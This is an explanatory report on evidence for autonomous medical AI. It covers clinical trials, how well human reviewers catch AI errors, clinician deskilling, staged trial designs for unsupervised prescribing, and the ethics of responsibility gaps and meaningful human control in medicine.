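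A randomised study could supply the missing comparison. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced one with Included Health, a US health care provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as under way.

For now, the best randomised evidence on a chatbot that interviews patients comes from two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned patients to use the PreA chatbot on their own, use it with a staff member's help, or go straight to a specialist. PreA took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

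Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes after patients had used the PreA chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Specialists saved a little over a minute per patient after allowing for the time they spent reading the chatbot's reports. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so the total time they spent explaining their problem rose. But they found communication easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without the chatbot.

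Specialists rated PreA's reports far more useful than the reports they received for the other patients, but those other reports gave only age and sex. A nurse's short summary would have been a fairer comparison. The trial did not measure whether patients recovered faster or specialists missed fewer diagnoses, so a three-minute consultation could have been either efficient or rushed.

Results were about the same whether or not a staff member helped patients use PreA, which suggests that patients can use the chatbot without help. Tao and colleagues say these results confirmed its "autonomous operation capability", but a specialist saw every patient afterwards, so PreA was autonomous only in taking notes.

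### What happens when the clinician leaves?

Sanjay Basu, a physician who reviewed the PreA trial, calls evidence from live care scarce and the existing trials narrow (Basu (2026)). They also share a feature that matters more for autonomy than their size:

| Trial | Errors | Work | Health | Who could still stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | More cancers found, same specificity | 44% less reading | Interval cancers no worse, within the margin | At least one radiologist |
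| Penda, first study | Fewer, judged from records | Longer visits | No clear difference | The clinical officer |
| Penda, randomised trial | Better diagnoses and plans on record | No time saved | No clear difference | The clinical officer |
| AMIE in Boston | No comparison | Live supervisor added | No comparison | The supervisor, then the clinician |
| PreA | Not measured against a control group | Shorter consultations | Not measured | The specialist |

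These results can't be applied to AI working alone, which could have a larger or smaller effect. Clinicians may reduce the software's effect by not following its advice. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but officers followed it fully in only 20%. Software that acted on its own advice might therefore have had a larger effect than the trial found.

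Clinicians may also prevent harm the software would otherwise cause. The panel judged 42 of the same 1,000 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If 4% of an autonomous system's urgent decisions were unsafe, a busy clinic network would soon injure someone. In a randomised trial of AMIE with heart specialists, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, though they often described these as mild. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists usually caught these errors and describes autonomous use as premature.

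The Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues removed the clinician, but its participants acted out written scenarios instead of seeking help for their own symptoms. No trial described here compared the health of patients who received decisions from a general-purpose AI model, with no clinician able to intervene, with that of patients under ordinary care.

### How to test AI alone without abandoning patients

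Researchers could not responsibly begin with such a comparison, but they could work up to it. Consider again the AI system that renews blood-pressure prescriptions. A trial might start with adults on a stable dose whose recent potassium and kidney tests were normal, and refer everyone else to a clinician. It would then remove the clinician in stages:

| Stage | The AI system | The clinician | Condition for moving on |
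|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides on each renewal but changes nothing | Decides as usual | No dangerous decision in 3,000 cases that independent reviewers check |
| Prior approval | Prepares each renewal | Approves it before it goes out | Few corrections, none of them serious |
| Later review | Issues the renewal | Checks it within a day | Harm stays below a preset limit |
| Randomised comparison | Issues renewals for one group | Treats the other group, and takes referrals from the first | Serious harm is no more common, within a preset margin |

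Penda has already used the first stage, running AI Consult silently for clinicians who did not have the tool. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the software had issued several red alerts that no clinician could see. A silent stage should therefore include a way to alert someone when the software detects an immediate danger to life. This would weaken the comparison slightly but might save a patient.

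In the later-review stage, patients would for the first time take tablets that no person had approved, so every patient would need a potassium test within two weeks. If 1% of these patients normally develop dangerous potassium levels, researchers would expect about ten cases among 1,000 patients. If they agreed to stop the trial at the sixteenth case, they would halt safe software about 5% of the time and software that doubled the risk about 84% of the time. A lower limit would catch dangerous software more often but also raise more false alarms. The trial should also pause if even one patient dies from a renewal that any competent clinician would have refused.

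The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board that reviewed the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study. Agweyu and colleagues did not set formal stopping rules for efficacy because the software only advised clinicians. That reason would not apply to a trial of AI acting without clinicians.

The final comparison would need about 39,000 patients per arm to rule out a rise in serious harm from 1.0% to 1.2%, as calculated earlier. MASAI recruited more people than that in 20 months by working within a national screening programme, so a health system that already renews thousands of prescriptions could probably run a trial this large. Patients would have to consent knowing that nobody would check the renewal, and they could ask for a clinician at any time.

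Two details could determine whether the result is meaningful. First, if a clinician steps in to prevent harm, researchers should count that as a failure of the software, even though the patient is fine. Otherwise the trial would once again test AI with a clinician rather than AI alone. Second, they must record all informal help. Officers in both groups of the Kenyan trial worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, which tends to make the groups' results more similar. That similarity makes it harder to show a benefit but easier to show non-inferiority. In a non-inferiority trial, a few nurses informally checking the AI group's prescriptions could therefore make unsafe software look safe.

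In a trial of AI alone, the software would also have to stay the same throughout. Halfway through the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because patients were waiting too long for replies. That was tolerable because a physician was watching every chat. Without that supervision, a new model should go back to silent running, perhaps for a shorter period if it makes the same decisions as the old one on stored cases.

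## Does human review catch the errors of medical AI?

In most of these trials a clinician could overrule the software, and most rules for medical AI assume that this clinician will notice and correct a wrong output. Five radiology societies noted in a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI will catch each other's mistakes. Clinicians catch some of the software's errors but accept others, and sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one.

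### When checking makes results worse

Suppose an AI system is wrong at rate e. Reviewers correct a share d of its errors and wrongly overturn a share f of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors that they introduce. If reviewers correct 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 4% of correct outputs, the results for 1,000 outputs are:

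| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 36 | 7.6% |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 11.2% |

Review lowers the error rate only if e is greater than f ÷ (d + f), which is 6.25% here. If better software brings e below that threshold, review adds more errors than it removes, even if the reviewers work as well as before. Their behaviour would probably change too. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one, which lowers d, but may also overturn fewer correct outputs, which lowers f.

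The formula treats all errors as equally serious. At an AI error rate of 5%, review corrects 30 errors and introduces 38, but most clinics would accept that exchange if the 30 were missed cancers and the 38 were unnecessary follow-up scans. The corrected errors need to be only about 1.3 times as harmful as the new ones for review to be worthwhile. The formula also ignores the cost of reviewers' time.

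### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following incorrect advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists in an experiment published in 2023. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Putting the results into the formula gives:

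| Radiologists | Right despite a wrong suggestion (d) | Wrong despite a correct suggestion (f) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Accepting every suggestion would have produced a 30% error rate. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, and the very experienced radiologists did only slightly better.

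These figures do not predict what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. An error rate of 30% is also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and a rating that is off by one BI-RADS category may make little difference to the patient.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently.

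False alarms had no such effect. On healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. For this product, the AI's misses were therefore more dangerous than its false alarms. A developer could make the software flag more cases, but this might slow readers, who took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none.

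Experience seems to help reviewers catch AI errors, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

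AI does not always mislead the people who use it. In a trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists harmfully adopted its error in only 12. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and AI advice led them to abandon a right judgement more often than to correct a wrong one (38 times against 29 in 560 assessments).

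### Wrong advice from a language model

A mark on a mammogram shows only where to look, whereas a language model can also give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study in which 44 physicians in Pakistan received six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

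Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

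In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions unaided, then showed them an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

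The citations helped physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice harder to resist. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's. Still, a reviewer who glances at a citation and finds it relevant may be less safe than one who sees no citation.

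### Do doctors improve on AI working alone?

CORA was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. The physicians' final accuracy across all questions was 82.6%, so they might have done slightly better by accepting all of CORA's answers.

An earlier trial produced a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases and could all use conventional references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

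Later trials have found clearer benefits for physicians than that one did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials. In one, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about how to manage patients but slowed the physicians down. In the other, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

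One reason may be that some cases are difficult for both doctors and AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI suggestions on screen and in 62.3% without them.

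The AI also made suggestions in the consultations where doctors could not see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, these doctors still gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see the suggestion. This difference was not statistically significant. The cases were deliberately hard and the doctors had no other references, but the result suggests that a reviewer without automation bias would still miss many of the AI's errors.

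All these comparisons used written or simulated cases, in which the doctor had no information the AI lacked. A doctor who can examine the patient may notice confusion or shortness of breath, and so catch errors that a doctor reading only the text would miss.

### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

A reviewer also has to remain able to do the task without AI. Much of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals linked such software to higher detection at every skill level.

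In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in a smaller share of colonoscopies done without AI after the centres introduced it. The share fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study.

The study was observational, so something other than skill loss could explain the fall in detection. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that it is unclear how patients in the later group came to be examined without AI, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. However, the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection rather than lowered it.

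The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. This makes skill loss a less convincing explanation. Either the software failed to make up for the lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues later described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

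Newer studies have not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
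| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had lost or gained skill. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, although the two studies counted different growths.

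*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline over three years at one Japanese centre. Doctors there worked both with and without AI throughout the study, which may have kept their unaided skills in practice. None of these studies followed doctors who had used AI since their first day of training, the group most likely never to have developed the skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that losing some practice is acceptable if doctors use the time for something more valuable, such as examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and measure performance with and without it separately. This would give a hospital early warning of a decline without requiring it to stop using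 AI.

### Google's test of review after the conversation

In the Boston study of AMIE, a physician watched every conversation live. An earlier study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), tested a less demanding arrangement with patient actors. A version called guardrailed AMIE interviewed each patient without giving any diagnosis or treatment advice, then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. Later, a physician read the transcript, edited the note and the message where necessary, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. This was still prior approval, even though the review came after the conversation, because the patient received no advice until the physician had signed off.

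The study used 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restriction, and the reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted each one. They approved AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the overall quality of the reviewed work as good in 68% of AMIE's cases, compared with 35% and 43% for the two human groups.

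The reviewers added little to AMIE's diagnoses. The independent physicians judged that editing improved diagnostic quality in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. When the reviewers edited the early-career physicians' initially weaker work, they improved the diagnosis in 12. This fits the formula's prediction that review does more good when the original work contains more errors.

These ratings may undervalue the review. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes, sometimes by removing the reasons for a diagnosis, and the independent physicians may have rated the shortened notes lower as a result. Reviewers were also consistently able to correct details that AMIE had made up. These corrections could matter a great deal to the patient even if the average rating did not improve.

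Review took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who can see ten patients in a morning could review only about 17 cases in the same time. A clinic that expects one physician to approve hundreds of cases a day is relying on much faster review than Vedadi and colleagues tested.

### What a reviewer needs

Effective review most obviously requires time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgements at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but time pressure appeared to make their errors larger. Working faster may therefore do harm that an error count would not show.

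Reviewers also need independent information. Someone who sees only the AI's summary of a blood-pressure patient can't notice a potassium result that the summary leaves out. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to decide before seeing its answer. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it.

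A second source of advice can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating that combined the judgements of three other AI models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings would be less useful if all the models made the same mistake.

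Reviewers need the authority to refuse an output and act differently. Physicians in the guardrailed AMIE study said they had too few options for escalating a case or contacting the patient directly. Thomas Dratsch told RSNA News that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. But accountability can also make people defensive, and under US malpractice law a doctor can be blamed either for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues point out.

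A clinician can have the authority to refuse an AI output without being able to overturn it alone. If a second clinician has to agree before any change, and the two make mistakes independently, the share of errors corrected in the earlier example falls from 60% to 36%, but the share of correct outputs wrongly overturned falls from 4% to 0.16%. With an AI error rate of 5%, the final error rate is then 3.4% instead of 5.8%. The second clinician would review only the 68 of every 1,000 cases that the first wants to change. Real clinicians share some misconceptions, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

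Finally, reviewers need **feedback on results**. If the software makes one mistake in 1,000 renewals and a clinician reviews 50 a day, an error comes up about once every four working weeks. If the clinician misses it, they may never find out. A clinic could mix in test cases with known errors, making sure none reaches a pharmacy. With about 90 such cases, it could estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch to within roughly ten percentage points. With test cases without errors, it could also measure how often reviewers overturn good decisions, which clinics rarely do.

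### Before, after or only a sample?

In a hypothetical clinic network, software handles 10,000 blood-pressure prescription renewals a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers take a minute to check each renewal and catch 60% of the errors in the ones they check.

| Oversight | Staff time per month | Errors found, out of 100 | When a reviewer finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of every renewal | 167 hours | 60 | Before the patient receives the tablets |
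| Later review of every renewal | 167 hours | 60 | Within a day, perhaps after the first dose |
| Audit of a random 5% | 8 hours | 3 | Days or weeks later |

**Prior approval** is the only one of the three that can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, so it suits decisions that are hard to reverse. But it causes delays, and a patient may run out of tablets while a correct renewal waits for a signature. If reviewers wrongly overturned 4% of correct outputs, they would also change nearly 400 correct renewals each month.

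Reviewing an AI's output after it takes effect is as much work as reviewing it beforehand, but it removes the wait. It is safe only if a reviewer can find an error before it does serious harm. Potassium usually rises over days, so checking a prescription renewal the next morning may be almost as good as checking it in advance. A review of advice to someone with chest pain can't wait that long. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and high-risk conversations are excluded.

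A **sample audit** protects few patients directly, but it can reveal a fault in the software. The audit in this example has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 errors (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If all the errors have the same cause, such as a laboratory that reports potassium in an unexpected format, finding one could lead the clinic to the other 99. If they are unrelated, the audit helps about three patients and leaves about 97 with the wrong prescription.

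A clinic can lighten its review as evidence accumulates, like a prescribing pilot in Utah, or review different patients in different ways. Suppose the software can sort its outputs into an easy 80%, of which 1% are wrong, and a difficult 20%, of which 21% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. If the reviewers from the first example check everything, they raise it to 5.8%, but if they check only the difficult cases, they lower it to 3.1% with a fifth of the work. This works only if the software can tell which cases are difficult, so the clinic would still have to audit some of the easy ones.

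## Why should a human remain responsible?

Human reviewers miss some of an AI system's errors and add others, so a clinic may have good reason to stop checking easy cases. It then needs a separate reason to keep a person responsible for those cases. The moral argument starts from what people owe a patient after an error: an explanation, a remedy where one is possible and, if somebody acted badly, an admission of fault. When software made the decision, the patient may struggle to find anyone they can fairly demand all three from.

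### How a harm can leave no one to blame

Blame normally requires both foresight and control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can weaken both for everyone involved.

The instructions for an ordinary product determine who is responsible for harm. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible because the fire risk is well known, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write reliable instructions for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. The user can't predict its behaviour, and the manufacturer no longer knows which rules it follows. If the machine then harms someone, neither had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

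This argument applies less well to most current medical software. A given version of a mammogram reader or language model usually doesn't retrain itself on each new patient, so a hospital can measure its error rate before relying on it. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistic cannot rule out an error in an individual case. But the clinic network in the earlier example knows that about 100 of its monthly renewals will be wrong. It doesn't deserve blame merely for failing to guess which 100 patients will be affected, though it may for accepting so many errors or for failing to book the potassium tests that would reveal the worst of them.

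*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a harder case. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record is confident that it is benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and orders no biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

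Whether a doctor deserves blame for accepting an AI's mistaken diagnosis depends partly on what else he could have done. Suppose he suspects cancer, the AI disagrees, and the AI is right in four out of five such cases. The AI's diagnosis is more likely to be correct, but the patient still has a one-in-five chance of cancer, which would usually justify a biopsy. If the AI were right 999 times in 1,000, deferring to it would be reasonable, and there might be nobody to blame in the rare case where it was wrong.

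### Blame is only one of the things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias identified one of four gaps. The table applies their categories to medicine.

| Gap | What is missing | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A developer, a hospital and a doctor each make a small mistake, and none could foresee the combined result |
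| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software diagnosed cancer |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A health authority cannot explain how a private company's software ranks its waiting list |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Engineers improve average accuracy and assume that doctors will catch dangerous doses |

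These gaps can exist without machine learning. Large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that no one is clearly at fault. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more people to the decision, and often a step that none of them can explain.

Each gap may need a different remedy. Software that explains its output might help the doctor talk to the patient, but explaining an error afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted it. A manager who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can deserve blame even if nobody can explain what it did. Training and clear duties may strengthen active responsibility more than any technical improvement.

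Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give practical reasons to care about blame. If people can routinely escape blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. A public that wants somebody to blame may settle on a scapegoat.

### Does choosing the software settle the matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, summarises the argument as saying that people decide to use AI and should take its opacity into account when they do. Doctors' reasoning can also be opaque, since unconscious bias may affect it, yet we still hold them responsible. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci similarly argues that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result.

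Lang and colleagues object that causing an outcome does not by itself make someone morally responsible for it, and that many people usually contribute to a medical decision. Showing that using the AI was standard practice also does not settle whether a doctor is responsible, because the standard itself might be too low.

Separating blame from the duty to answer resolves much of this disagreement. In Giubilini's example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own does not deserve blame, but he owes the family an explanation and should apologise. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would expect to find behind it owes neither. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, whose account Giubilini follows, says the difference is that drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, while the person opening the door had no duty to guard against breaking the vase.

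Doctors have a duty to guard against harming patients. A doctor who reasonably relies on an AI diagnosis that turns out to be wrong is therefore more like the lorry driver. Tigard is right that someone remains answerable, and Matthias may still be right that no one deserves blame.

Another proposal, from Lang and colleagues, is for clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies to voluntarily **accept shares of responsibility in advance**, including for errors that are not their fault. The radiologist would then not carry the whole burden. But a patient who has to approach four parties, each responsible for a quarter of the error, may be no better off than one with nobody to approach. Shared responsibility would work better if one party had to reply to the patient and then settle the shares with the others.

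Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they relieve people of choices in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor who must give the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. But that relief is partly an illusion, because somebody still has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient, the sicker patient or the one who arrived first, and both families could reasonably ask who made that decision.

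### Would compensation be enough?

A fund could pay injured patients without asking who was at fault, which might get them money faster than a lawsuit would. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is valuable but incomplete. A rich company can treat payments as a cost of doing business, and a fund that pays for injuries does nothing about reckless conduct that injures no one. Paying one patient also doesn't ensure that the next is protected from the same danger.

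The gap in responsibility still matters even if AI causes fewer deaths overall, because the total does not show who bears the risk. Suppose software cuts serious prescribing errors from 100 a year to 70, but raises them from 10 to 30 among patients with kidney disease. Those patients would have a legitimate complaint, even though the software reduces errors in total.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept some harms without blaming anyone, as societies do when a well-built bridge collapses, but only if the technology reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and is as safe as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that it is sometimes acceptable for no one to be blamed. But they doubt that engineers should decide how safe the technology must be, because that depends on what patients are willing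 to risk as well as on what engineers can build.

### What counts as human control?

If responsibility requires control, one solution is to design systems that people can really control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that being in the loop is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two conditions that a system must meet.

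The first, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A doctor would normally stop an ACE inhibitor if a patient became pregnant, because it can harm the fetus. Software that checked only blood pressure and potassium would renew the drug, even if it handled nearly every other patient correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that performed well but told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it failed when shown a husky in the snow.

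The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. For example, nobody meets the condition if the programmers know that the software ignores pregnancy but think prescribing is the doctors' problem, while the doctors accept responsibility but believe the software checks for pregnancy.

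Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. In the weapons debate, some writers insisted that a human must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others replied that commanders can keep control by planning carefully where and when to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that commanders can exercise control at a distance, but doubt that they currently understand these weapons well enough to do so.

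A clinic's medical director could control a prescribing system in a similar way, for example by restricting it to adults on a stable dose with recent blood tests, excluding anyone who could become pregnant, and switching it off if errors rose. The director would then have more control over the outcomes than a junior doctor who sees each renewal for a few seconds. This works only if the director has studied the system's failures and can stop it even when that would cost the clinic money.

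The two conditions do not settle what the system ought to do. A company could design software to sell unnecessary drugs and keep tight control of it, and the software would follow the company's reasons perfectly. People still have to decide whose reasons should count, and in medicine the patient's should come first.

### The clinician who signs for everything

When people lack this control, a formal requirement for human approval can make matters worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and the organisations behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control.

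Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, and the designers had left the operators to infer conditions that the automated system could measure directly.

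A clinician who signs off on AI prescriptions could end up in the same position. If she approves 400 renewals a day at a minute each, the work takes six hours and 40 minutes. If the software gets 1% wrong and she catches 60% of those errors, as in the earlier example, she signs between one and two incorrect renewals a day, or about 350 in a working year of 220 days.

When a reviewer misses a warning in one of 350 cases, the error is the predictable result of a job that no one could do perfectly, and most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed that job. An investigator who looks only at that case will probably find that the warning was in the record and that the reviewer had a chance to read it, so the error will look like carelessness. The reviewer may still be at fault for some of the misses, for example if she approved renewals without opening them.

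Elish's evidence comes from accidents and how they were reported, so it does not show how often clinicians take the blame for AI errors. A hospital can still use it to check whether its clinicians have the time, information and authority to review AI output effectively. A clinician who lacks any of these has little control over the decision, even though her approval makes her the person named as responsible for it.

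### What is different about medicine?

A patient comes to a doctor for help, reveals private facts and accepts risks on the doctor's advice, whereas a driver who injures a stranger had no prior relationship with that person. Giubilini argues that serving the patient's interests partly defines the relationship between doctor and patient, so a doctor whose diagnosis causes harm owes an explanation even before anyone knows whether there was negligence.

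**Disclosure** depends on someone noticing the error and having a duty to tell the patient. Software that misread potassium results from one laboratory could quickly list every patient affected, which a doctor who made the same mistake might not be able to do from memory. But a clinic would still have to decide to contact those patients, arrange new tests and explain what went wrong.

An apology is harder to automate. A chatbot can write a tactful one, but it has no conduct to regret and cannot commit to behaving differently. A medical director can apologise sincerely for a system they chose and can change, so the apology need not come from a doctor who saw the case beforehand.

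Professional discipline protects future patients by retraining dangerous doctors, restricting their work or removing their licences. Regulators cannot discipline software this way, although withdrawing a faulty version may protect more people, and sooner, than suspending one doctor. Withdrawal does not deal with any executive who ignored warnings about that version. If professional discipline does not cover executives, replacing doctors with software could move decisions away from people a regulator can sanction.

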